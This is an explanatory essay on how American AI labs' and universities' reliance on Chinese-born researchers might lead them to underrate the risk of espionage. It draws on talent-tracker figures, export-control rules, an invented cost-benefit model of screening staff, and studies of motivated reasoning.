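# How dependence on Chinese-born researchers shapes what AI labs and universities say about espionage

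## What are labs, universities and their critics disagreeing about?

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Suppose one of them wants to hire a Chinese national (a citizen of the People's Republic of China) for an engineering job with access to model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The candidate may be the best person for the job, but the lab knows that Chinese intelligence would like those weights and may be able to pressure her. The lab can hire her on ordinary terms, look into her background and contacts first, offer her a job with less access to the weights, or turn her down.

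American labs face this choice often because many of their researchers come from China. Universities, which train many of the same people, face a version of it too. In April 2026 two Republican senators, Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, wrote to nine AI companies to ask how many Chinese nationals each employs, how many of them can access model weights, and which posts, if any, it closes to them. The Office of Senator Jim Banks published the letter in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

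Labs, universities and their critics disagree about the answer to that last question and about who should give it. Labs and universities need Chinese-born researchers, and their critics suspect that this need influences what they say about espionage.

### What a spy could want from a lab

Model weights are the obvious target, because a thief who has them can run and adapt the model without paying for the research behind it. The senators compare this to stealing a finished product rather than a blueprint.

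Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished know-how about training and running models, are also worth stealing. A person can carry them in memory, and some of the most valuable are short enough to leak in a phone call or a chat at a party. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen model goes out of date, but a thief with the necessary chips and engineers can use a stolen method to improve every model they train afterwards.

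Espionage can also target a lab's plans and private discussions. An OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, faces charges of secretly installing a recorder in a conference room, according to the Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

Hackers can target model weights, which are stored in large files on servers. Know-how is harder to steal by hacking and easier to get from people. RAND's earlier study of weights, written with the security company Irregular, identified 38 distinct methods of attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six for algorithmic secrets, five of which depend on what people say or let others see. One is elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly technical conversation until the researcher reveals something without noticing.

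This is why the debate focuses on staff. Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages what they can reach, by choice or under pressure. A foreign intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee, threaten a relative, or train its own candidate and help that person get hired. The specialists RAND consulted ranked human methods like these as the most serious threat to algorithmic secrets. RAND consulted only 20 people, who were judging what is feasible, so the ranking doesn't measure how often such thefts happen. Much of their concern was about careless talk by loyal employees, who could be of any nationality.

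Outsiders also target staff. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) describes an alleged Russian agent who followed employees of the defence company Palantir to their homes. A rule against hiring Chinese nationals would not have applied to him or to the Saudi engineer.

The lab with the vacancy can keep the new engineer from the weights by moving her to another team, but she will still learn how her colleagues train the next model unless the lab also restricts who knows its training methods.

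### Birthplace, citizenship, ethnicity and ties

People who argue about Chinese espionage often conflate four facts about a person: birthplace, citizenship, ancestry and pay from the Chinese state. A woman born in Shanghai may have been a US citizen for twenty years. A Chinese national may have lived in California since childhood and have nobody left in China. An American with Chinese grandparents may never have visited China. A researcher with no Chinese ancestry may be paid by a Chinese state programme, and is the only one of the four with a current financial tie to a foreign state.

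The senators' letter uses all of these except birthplace. Banks and Grassley begin with a Chinese national whom a jury convicted of stealing Google's secrets. They then cite a 2025 report that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of policy, and that people with family or money on the mainland are especially easy to pressure. But they ask for a count of Chinese nationals. That count would leave out a naturalised American whose parents live in Beijing, though by the senators' own account he is among the most exposed. Their evidence about ethnicity also covers only whom the ministry approaches, not how many of those people agree to help.

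The available measures divide along the same lines. Deemed-export licensing starts from citizenship. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code, even in conversation, to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's country. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident (green-card holder), or a protected refugee or asylee. The employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country, and the Commerce Department goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). When deciding whether to grant a licence, officials also consider the person's birthplace, other citizenships,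 military service, and family or property in the United States.

The rule lets a company hire anyone with permission to work, but the company must keep that person away from controlled technology until the licence arrives. Most university science is unaffected, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* exempt "fundamental research", meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Frontier labs publish much less of what they know, so the exemption covers less of their work.

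The State Department, which controls arms exports, defines nationality more broadly than the Commerce Department does. It counts every citizenship a foreign person holds or has held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, and the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* lists country of birth as well. The State Department would therefore still count an engineer who was born in China and became a Canadian citizen as Chinese, even though the Commerce Department would treat that engineer as Canadian.

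Personnel vetting means checking someone's background, contacts, finances and conduct before and during sensitive access, so it can examine their ties directly. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article in an online law and policy journal, points to the guidelines the government uses for security clearances, which weigh foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Access limits may or may not depend on nationality. A lab can restrict model weights to people who need them for their work, regardless of nationality, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department demanded a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models. A visa ban can only affect people who need a visa, so it is a citizenship measure, though a government can limit it to those with past ties to a particular employer or university.

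The same four people fare very differently under these rules:

| Measure | Born in China, now a US citizen | Chinese national with a green card | Born in China, now Canadian, on a US work visa | Chinese national on a US work visa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce deemed-export rule | Exempt | Exempt | Counts as Canadian | Counts as Chinese |
| State Department arms-export rules | Exempt | Exempt | Counts as Canadian and Chinese | Counts as Chinese; policy is to deny a licence |
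| Visa ban on Chinese nationals | No effect | Usually no effect | No effect | Applies |
| Lab rule closing a post to Chinese nationals | No effect | Applies | No effect | Applies |
| Vetting for foreign ties | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |

None of these measures formally uses ethnicity, but it comes in through claims about whom Chinese intelligence approaches, and through the fear that a hurried vetting officer will treat a Chinese surname as a tie to China. Citizenship rules also miss some cases. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, reported for *The Washington Post* that the engineer in the OpenAI case had a green card. The deemed-export rule therefore did not apply to him.

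### What counts as discounting

Critics say that labs and universities discount the risk of espionage, meaning that they give it less weight, in words or in spending, than the available evidence warrants. To support this charge, critics have to show both what evidence an institution had and how it responded.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang argue in *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* that an accusation is weak evidence on its own, and that an attempt to spy does not prove that anyone stole technology. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the paper in November 2026, after reports that a suspected Chinese operative had targeted the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hannas and Chang say policymakers should neither dismiss an allegation because it is inconvenient nor treat it as fact because it suits them. By that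 standard, a university that ignores a documented case is discounting evidence of espionage, but one that declines to act on a rumour is not.

Someone can think the danger of espionage is grave and still think a ban on Chinese nationals is a bad way to meet it. A Just Security article opposes shutting foreign staff out of frontier models, but it also recommends rigorous scrutiny of anyone who could move raw weights. Critics who count every objection to a ban as complacency will overestimate how common complacency is.

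A lab's public silence about Chinese spies is harder to interpret, partly because security teams rarely publicize what they find. The lab may think spies are unimportant, but it may also be keeping quiet about an investigation, avoiding a lawsuit, or trying not to cast suspicion on its own employees.

Spending is better evidence of how seriously a lab takes espionage, though it can also mislead. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reported that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work so far in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. A company that considered spying a minor problem would be unlikely to hire that many. The figures don't show whether 33 is enough or how many of them deal with insiders. A small security budget shows discounting only if the lab set it low because it underestimated the danger. Strong protection slows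 research and hinders collaboration, so a lab in a race may judge the threat correctly and still decline to pay for it. Such underspending may be reckless, but a lab with no Chinese-born staff would be tempted to do the same.

### The two positions

Defenders of open recruitment point out that most leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. According to Just Security, the country leads partly because it attracts them. These researchers can work elsewhere, and the main alternative is China, which recruits through state programmes such as Qiming. On this view, a ban would cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent, because an engineer who might never have taken secrets to China would have a reason to go there with everything she has already learned. It would also discourage students who have not yet applied. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that in April 2026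 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster route to citizenship for them.

This argument is strong for the research workforce as a whole, but weaker for the few jobs with access to model weights. Closing those jobs to Chinese nationals would hardly end the country's lead by itself, and a single thief in one of them could do enormous damage. Defenders of openness can reply that researchers would see even a narrow ban as a sign of broader restrictions to come. That may be true, but the prediction needs evidence.

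The critics' best argument is that labs are badly placed to judge the risk, and it holds even if everything in the previous two paragraphs is right. A lab gets the whole benefit of a good hire, but if the hire goes wrong, much of the loss falls on the country. The lab also holds most of the evidence, since outsiders cannot see its access logs or internal investigations. An institution in that position will find it easy to believe, sincerely, that the danger is small, so its reassurances are worth little until someone without the same stake has checked them. Banks and Grassley ask for numbers, as anyone unwilling to take the companies' word would, and stop well short of demanding a ban.

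This argument could be used to discredit anyone. Someone's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false. Politicians have interests too, and Hannas and Chang warn that interested parties may use an unresolved case to support what they already believed. It is also unclear who would be a better judge. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

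Labs could therefore be right about openness but wrong about espionage. The two sides disagree less about the engineer's application than their rhetoric suggests, because both would want the lab to vet her carefully before giving her access to the model weights. They disagree about whether her citizenship alone should decide the outcome, and whether anyone outside the lab should be able to check how it made the decision.

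## How much does American AI depend on researchers from China?

No frontier lab publishes a count of the Chinese nationals it employs, so Senators Banks and Grassley asked for one. Researchers have instead counted people whose careers are public, mainly people who publish conference papers. By that measure, American AI depends heavily on researchers from China. In 2022, slightly more of the leading AI researchers at American companies and universities had an undergraduate degree from China than from the United States. It is much less certain that the same is true inside the frontier labs.

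### Counting conference authors

The most quoted figures come from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, launched in 2020. MacroPolo sampled authors of papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that accepts between a fifth and a quarter of submissions, and recorded where each author took a first degree, went to graduate school and worked at the time. It used the country of the first degree as a stand-in for origin, so "Chinese-origin" in these figures means someone whose first degree is from a Chinese university.

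The first sample covered 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Of these, 29% had been educated in China and 20% in the United States. But 59% worked or studied at American institutions, compared with 11% at Chinese ones. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) attributed the American lead to immigration, since two-thirds of the researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees abroad, and the largest group came from China.

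By 2022 the Chinese-origin share of all authors had risen to 47%, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). At American institutions it had risen from 27% to 38%, while the American-origin share had risen from 31% to 37%, according to *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?*, an article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours more visas for AI researchers. The share from all other countries at American institutions fell from 42% to 25%.

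MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series at Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment. Their *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers NeurIPS 2025. China had now educated 57% of the conference's authors and the United States 13%. For the first time in the series, more of them worked in China than in the United States. Even so, the Chinese-origin share of researchers working in the United States had risen another four percentage points since 2022.

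| Conference and source | All authors with a Chinese first degree | Authors working in the US | Authors working in China | US-based authors with a Chinese first degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 29% | 59% | 11% | 27% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | 47% | 42% | 28% | 38% |
| 2022, Carnegie | 46% | 46% | 27% | – |
| 2025, Carnegie | 57% | 34% | 41% | 4 points above 2022 |

The two rows for 2022 disagree, so adding Carnegie's four points to MacroPolo's 38% would be unreliable. Carnegie's other totals allow a rough check. In those totals, 13% of the authors have American first degrees, and 89% of that group work in the United States, where they make up about a third of the authors. Of the Chinese-origin authors, 31% work outside China. If all of them worked in the United States, they would make up about half of the authors there. The true share must be lower, since some work in Singapore,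 Britain and elsewhere.

Carnegie also changed how it chose its sample. MacroPolo had drawn authors at random, whereas Damien Ma and Yang used the 10,280 of 25,677 authors whose full careers they could trace. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the career histories came from OpenReview, a paper submission website where researchers fill in their own profiles. AI tools processed the data and humans checked the results. If Chinese students complete their profiles more or less diligently than engineers at Google, the shares will be skewed in an unknown direction.

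*The Economist* made its own count of researchers at the 2025 conference. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, it found that half had begun their careers in China and that about 37% of the top researchers now worked there. Carnegie's figures for the same event are 57% and 41%. The choice of method can change the results by several points, so small changes from one edition to the next are weak evidence, but both counts show the same large shift since 2019.

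### The 38% figure

In the tracker's original data, 38% of top-tier researchers at American institutions in 2022 had a first degree from China. This is the tracker's best-known number, and people often apply it to the wrong group. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a Nikkei Asia article, describes it correctly.

The web page *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled "Version 3.0" and hosted at an archive address for MacroPolo, gives 38% as the figure for all authors at NeurIPS 2024, wherever they work. It also says that 11% of China-educated researchers stay in China, down from 16% in 2019. MacroPolo's own figure for 2019 was 34%, and Carnegie's for 2025 is 69%. Anyone relying on this page would conclude that China is keeping a smaller share of its graduates, when that share has risen.

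There are other reasons to distrust the page. It lists more than 9,000 papers from three conferences as its source, but only 4,622 researchers. NeurIPS 2025 alone had more than five times that many authors. MacroPolo also announced in its closing notice on the same site that it would publish no new work there, and the genuine third edition is Carnegie's.

### Who stays and who still comes

American AI can rely on Chinese-origin researchers only if they stay in the country, and most of those in one sample did. Matt Sheehan, who helped to build the first tracker, and Sophie Zhuang took the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in its 2019 sample and looked up where they worked six years later. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were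 in other countries.

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still finishing doctorates or working as postdocs. More than half of the company group worked for seven large technology firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. The sample was only 100 people, so the margin of error is about seven points either way, but even at the low end a large majority stayed. They did so through a pandemic, long visa delays and a series of federal investigations of Chinese-born scientists.

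The ten who left were a small but important group. Two founded companies, two took senior AI posts at large Chinese technology firms, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and later started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

All 100 had reached the United States by 2019, though, so the study shows how well the country keeps researchers, not whether it still attracts them. The evidence on attracting them is worse. In 2019, 56% of Chinese-origin authors were in the United States. By 2025, 69% were working in China, so at most 31% could have been in the United States. For every American-origin researcher in China, Carnegie counted 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States in 2022 and 30 in 2025.

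The proportion who come has fallen, but the number of Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions has probably grown. Multiplying the columns in the table shows that they made up about 16% of all NeurIPS authors in both 2019 and 2022 and no more than 18% in 2025, and the conference accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. Many of these researchers arrived years ago, so the total can keep rising for some time after arrivals begin to drop. Fortune (2026), reporting on a Stanford study, described the flow of AI experts into the United States as slowing dramatically.

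Damien Ma and Yang offer two explanations. Chinese graduates can find good jobs in AI at home, and American visa rules have made it harder for them to leave, especially for graduate students in science and engineering. Ma described pay at Chinese AI companies as "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Since 15 September 2026, Beijing has also restricted foreign travel by individuals who breach its export controls. The Carnegie figures can't separate the effects of these causes, which matters for policy because Washington could reverse its visa rules but can do nothing about the quality of jobs in China.

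### Inside the companies

The best-documented team is Meta's Superintelligence Lab. When Mark Zuckerberg announced it in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to a memo described in Metz and Tan's *New York Times* article, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. According to an opinion article on Magzter, which covered 12 recruits, including one who arrived from Apple soon afterwards, eight had graduated from universities in mainland China. According to a longer leaked list of the lab's first members, half were from China.

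These were star hires for one project. Metz and Tan also report that new staff in Meta's AI division hear a joke that they need two languages, the company's in-house programming language and Mandarin. The joke suggests that the pattern extends beyond the stars, but it doesn't show how far. Neither do the roughly 6,300 H-1B work visas that Meta had approved in 2025, because they cover every nationality and every kind of skilled job.

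The share appears to be lower at OpenAI. *The Economist* found that 15% of the people credited on GPT-5 held at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of a *Washington Post* article by Damien Ma. That is under half of the 38% for American institutions as a whole. The count included second and third degrees, so the tracker's narrower test would give 15% or less. The credits on a commercial product may include many people who aren't researchers, which would lower the share. Even so, this is the only one of these figures that covers the makers of a whole frontier model, and it is a reason for caution in applying the conference percentages to a lab.

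Many conference authors are students or professors rather than lab staff. Frontier labs leave much of their best work unpublished, so the people who know the most about their algorithmic secrets may publish least. Author lists also leave out the security engineers and system administrators who may have the most direct access to model weights.

### A first degree is not a passport

Two well-known careers show the limits of the tracker's method, which uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin. Fei-Fei Li, one of the most prominent AI scientists in the United States, grew up in Sichuan but would count as American because she took her first degree at Princeton. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and would count as Chinese whatever passport he held. He did his most famous work, a design for very deep neural networks that nearly all generative models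 now use, at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Because MacroPolo classified institutions by the location of their headquarters, he would have counted then as a Chinese-origin researcher "at a US institution" even though he did not live in the United States. He is now a professor at MIT and works part-time for Google DeepMind.

The method therefore misses people who left China before university, including Chinese nationals who came to America as undergraduates. It also counts people who have since become US citizens. Many established researchers are probably in this second group, since most of the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced have spent many years in the US. If so, a rule against Chinese nationals would affect far fewer than 38% of these researchers, and a rule covering only visa holders would affect fewer still. None of the published data shows how many researchers either rule would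 affect.

Figures for doctoral students come closer to measuring citizenship because the federal government records visa status. Temporary-visa holders earned 58% of American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, while citizens and permanent residents earned 37%, according to ITIF (2025). The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), which used a wider set of subjects, put non-citizens at nearly half of graduates with AI-relevant doctorates.

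Both figures cover all foreign countries together, so China's share has to be estimated. NCSES's *Nearly Half of 2023 U.S. Doctorate Recipients with Temporary Visas*, from the federal agency that surveys doctorates, puts China and India together at almost half of the visa-holders across all subjects. NCSES's *Residence of 2017–19 U.S. S&E doctorate recipients on temporary visas* counts 15,800 people from China among 44,450 visa-holders with new science and engineering doctorates, or 36%. If the same proportion held in computer science today, Chinese nationals would be earning about a fifth of American doctorates in the subject. The real share could be several points higher or lower, because the mix of nationalities varies by field.

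Sheehan estimated in Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of AI research in the United States. His estimate fits the conference data and is probably about right for published work. Figures for the labs range from about 15% of the people behind one model to more than half of one elite team.

### Could American labs replace them?

A lab may draw a large share of its researchers from China without depending on them. If it could replace each one with someone nearly as good, losing a third of its researchers would be disruptive but survivable.

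In 2020, MacroPolo considered an extreme case in which every Chinese-origin researcher in the United States had to return to China. The United States would lose 29% of its top-tier AI researchers and two-thirds of its lead over China, whose total would more than double. If only students had to leave, the United States would lose 32% of its top-tier AI students. The exercise assumes that everyone goes back to China and that nobody replaces them, so it estimates the immediate effect rather than the effect years later. It also treats all researchers as interchangeable, which could understate the damage if a departing engineer is the only person who understands part of a training system.

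The labs' hiring suggests that senior researchers are hard to replace. Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure senior people from competitors, which it wouldn't do if the next candidate were almost as useful. ITIF claims a broader shortage, citing a forecast by the consultancy Bain that half of AI jobs could be unfilled by 2027. But that forecast covers 1.3 million jobs of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of a shortage among the few thousand people who can advance a frontier model.

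A single lab is also more exposed than the country, because it can lose researchers to American rivals as well as to China. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, wrote in 2025 that he had left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. Another researcher of the same name left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent, where he became chief AI scientist, so both OpenAI and the United States lost him. Lab managers have reason to fear either kind of departure, so they may feel more dependent on their Chinese-born staff than the national figures justify.

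Over a longer period the United States could train more of its own citizens or recruit more from other countries, but neither is going especially well. MacroPolo found that India, the other large source, was keeping more of its researchers at home by 2022. The White House report found that American universities were producing AI graduates more slowly than demand was growing, as far as anyone could measure demand. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* traces the problem to schools, where American pupils' mathematics scores have fallen to the levels of two decades ago. A reform that began with today's 14-year-olds would produce its first doctorates in the late 2030s.

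China needs the exchange of researchers less than it did. About a quarter of the researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model startled American companies in January 2025, had studied or worked at American institutions, according to a Hoover Institution analysis that Fortune summarised. Brookings therefore exaggerates when it describes the team as entirely educated in China. But Hoover has since extended its analysis to 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek papers, up to the V4 model of April 2026, and more than half had never worked or studied outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States returned to China, however long they had stayed.

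The DeepSeek group includes only people who ended up in China, so it cannot show how many Chinese graduates of American universities leave. Sheehan and Zhuang's figure of 87 out of 100 is better evidence on that. But the DeepSeek group does show that a Chinese company can now build a leading model mostly with people who never needed an American degree or job. A talented student in Beijing therefore gives up less by staying than she would have in 2019. American labs may have to find replacements for some of the researchers they used to get from China, even if the US government adds no new restrictions.

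## Why might that dependence lead an institution to discount espionage?

A lab that would struggle to replace its Chinese-born researchers has a reason to dislike any security measure that might drive them away. The lab bears the measure's drawbacks at once, while much of the harm from a theft falls on other people, perhaps years later. Such a lab could screen its staff too little even if everyone who works there is honest and patriotic.

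### Who pays for screening and who pays for theft

If a lab vets everyone who can reach its model weights or training methods, some candidates may withdraw rather than hand over bank records and a list of relatives abroad, and others may accept a rival's offer while they wait for an answer. Chinese-born employees who pass may resent being asked questions their colleagues were not, and those who fail may sue for discrimination. The more of its staff have family in China, the more a lab stands to lose in each of these ways.

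Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. He therefore ruled out any measure that would halve the speed of research or annoy researchers so much that they left for a nearby competitor. He also ruled out requiring security clearances for everyone at a frontier lab, because too many essential staff are not citizens. Many staff can also afford to leave. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, about 600 current and former OpenAI employees reportedly sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, an average of $11 million each.

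The harm from a theft is much easier for a lab to overlook. Brundage points out that if the public never finds out, the company may not suffer, even though its users and national security do. The lab may never find out either, because a sudden improvement in a Chinese company's next model could come from a stolen method or from its engineers discovering the same method themselves. Even when somebody can trace the harm, the lab will not necessarily pay for all of it. An article in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, notes that a liable AI company can pay only what it can afford, so the victims bear the remaining losses.

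*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) gives a banking example of an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders. When a customer disputed a card transaction, an American bank had to refund the money or show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually refuse refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure. They spent more on security than American banks but suffered more fraud, apparently because staff became careless when they knew complaints would go nowhere. A lab with a large security budget may likewise use it badly.

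The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that externalities may lead private firms into "rational underinvestment" in computer security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about frontier labs. It estimates that a lab using private money could defend itself against moderately sophisticated attackers within about a year, and against highly sophisticated ones within two or three. Defence against the best-funded states would take at least five years and need government help. Each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, and most of the benefit goes to the public.

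These pressures act on any lab, but dependence on Chinese-born staff makes one kind of security, the screening of people, especially expensive.

### A small model

To test the argument, let p be the chance that an insider commits a serious theft in a given year, and r the share of such thefts that a screening programme would prevent. A theft costs the lab L and everyone else S. Screening costs the lab C a year and costs the country D a year by driving talented people to foreign rivals.

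The lab gains from screening if r·p·L > C.

The country gains if r·p·(L + S) > C + D.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 5%, r is 0.4, L is $2 billion, S is $20 billion and C is $150 million. Screening then lowers the yearly chance of a theft by two percentage points (0.4 × 5%), which saves the lab an average of $40 million a year. That is less than the $150 million screening costs, so the lab declines.

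Screening would save the country 2% of $22 billion, or $440 million a year. If D is zero, the country comes out $290 million ahead when the lab screens. If D is $500 million, screening costs $650 million in all, so the lab's selfish decision not to screen is also the right one for the country.

The table shows what happens when one or two of the invented numbers change.

| Invented case | Lab's yearly gain from screening | Country's yearly gain from screening |
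|---|---|---|
| Original numbers, D = 0 | –$110m | +$290m |
| Original numbers, D = $500m | –$110m | –$210m |
| Screening prevents only a tenth of thefts (r = 0.1), D = 0 | –$140m | –$40m |
| Theft costs others twice as much (S = $40bn), D = $500m | –$110m | +$190m |
| Theft costs the lab more (L = $10bn), D = $500m | +$50m | –$50m |

In the last case, the lab screens when the country would prefer it didn't. A selfish lab ignores D as well as S, so it may turn away people the country would want it to keep. Critics of the labs usually mention only the opposite error.

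*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of companies that deploy AI, treats outside losses in a similar way. It multiplies the firm's expected loss from a breach by 1 + e, where e is the harm to outsiders relative to the harm to the firm. In its invented example, e is 10. The model also shows that regulation may only partly solve the problem, because a regulator can restrict what a firm deploys without being able to control how well the firm defends itself. Washington would face a similar difficulty if it told labs whom to hire but couldn't see how carefully they watched their hires.

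The simple version slightly favors the labs. When an engineer quits over screening and joins an American competitor, her old lab counts the loss in C, but she still works for an American company, so the country loses less than C + D. The calculation must also be done separately for each measure, since a ban on Chinese nationals and a background check for everyone will have different values of r, C and D.

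### The numbers nobody has

The dispute depends mostly on S, r and D, and nobody has measured any of them.

Estimates of S differ enormously. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that theft could help China develop advanced general AI first and win a "strategic monopoly on global power". If he is right, $20 billion is far too low. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes conditions under which S would be much smaller. If companies stopped increasing their spending on training and spent far more on running their models, someone who stole a model's weights would save only the training cost and would still have to pay the larger cost of running it. Under the same conditions, however, a stolen method for running models more cheaply would become more valuable.

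The share of thefts that screening prevents is hard to observe because a spy who is deterred from applying leaves no record. It can also fall over time, since someone may threaten an honest engineer two years after the background check.

As for D, a high share of established Chinese-origin researchers stayed in the United States, which suggests that they don't leave easily. But people who decide never to come may account for most of D.

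Even the value of p is a guess. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. There may have been none, or some may have gone unnoticed or unannounced. Small changes in p matter. If it were 1% rather than 5% in the original example, the country would save only $88 million a year and would not want the programme even if D were zero.

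With so little evidence, people have to use their judgement. A lab executive will be more comfortable assuming that S is low and D is high, and a China hawk assuming the reverse.

### How an honest person reaches a convenient conclusion

Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. People accept weaker evidence for conclusions they want to reach than for ones they don't, usually without noticing. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals drift into compromised positions while still believing in their own integrity.

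The best experiments also come from auditing. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. They told half to imagine that the company being audited had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The difference is modest, but the auditors had no money at stake and had only read a sentence about who their client was.

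In a second experiment, volunteers acted as advisers to the buyer or the seller of a fictional company and then privately estimated its value. The researchers paid them extra for getting close to an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. Sellers' advisers still gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but they were $4.2 million below the experts. Whether the volunteers earned a fixed fee or a share of their client's gains made no significant difference to these private estimates. If the same is true of labs, a security chief on a fixed salary could be as biased as a founder with billions in shares, because both are on the lab's side.

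George Loewenstein's research is more relevant here because it concerns rules rather than prices. He and his colleagues found that doctors and financial planners were biased when they judged conflict-of-interest policies for their own professions, according to Carnegie Mellon University. He got the idea when he heard doctors object to a new hospital policy and wondered whether their objections would sound as ridiculous if they concerned another field. Researchers could test lab executives the same way, by asking them to judge a screening rule for chip factories or drug companies and then the same rule for labs.

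None of these experiments involved espionage or took place in an AI lab. They make it plausible that labs underrate the risk, but can't show that any particular lab does.

Fear of seeming racist can have the same effect without any financial interest. An executive who proposes looking more closely at employees with relatives in China has to explain herself to those employees, most or all of whom have done nothing wrong. If she stays silent and somebody steals a training method, few people will blame her personally. Her fear is partly justified, since a careless review would treat people as suspects because of their ancestry. The fear becomes a security problem when it also stops her from asking neutral questions, such as who copied 10,000 files last weekend.

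The effect of loyalty among colleagues is harder to assess. A manager who has worked beside someone for five years may dismiss warning signs that a stranger would report. But she may also be right to trust him, because she knows things about him that no background check would reveal. Moore and colleagues let some advisers get to know their clients first and found no significant effect on bias. But they talked for only a few minutes, and people who have built a model together know each other far better.

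An institution can also avoid finding out about espionage. If a lab doesn't record who opens which files, it will discover few thefts, and its executives can truthfully say that they know of very few. They can then cite that low number as a reason not to pay for better records.

Experiments show that people sometimes avoid inconvenient information. *Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, combined studies in which more than 6,500 participants could easily learn how their choices would affect someone else. About 40% chose not to, and people behaved less generously when they could choose not to know.

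Selfishness explains only part of willful ignorance. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026), people divided money between themselves and a charity, or between two charities. About 23% avoided information about the consequences of their choice when their own money was at stake, and about 20% did so when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Some apparently disliked making trade-offs, and others weren't paying attention. A lab may likewise keep poor records because its security team is overworked, rather than because it wants to avoid finding espionage.

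### Reasons for a lab to take spies seriously

Labs also have a strong interest in preventing espionage, because they own valuable secrets. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. In the invented example, a lab acting only in its own interest would pay for screening if a theft cost it more than $7.5 billion, less than 1% of that valuation. A theft might easily do that much damage, though a company that kept its customers afterwards might lose far less.

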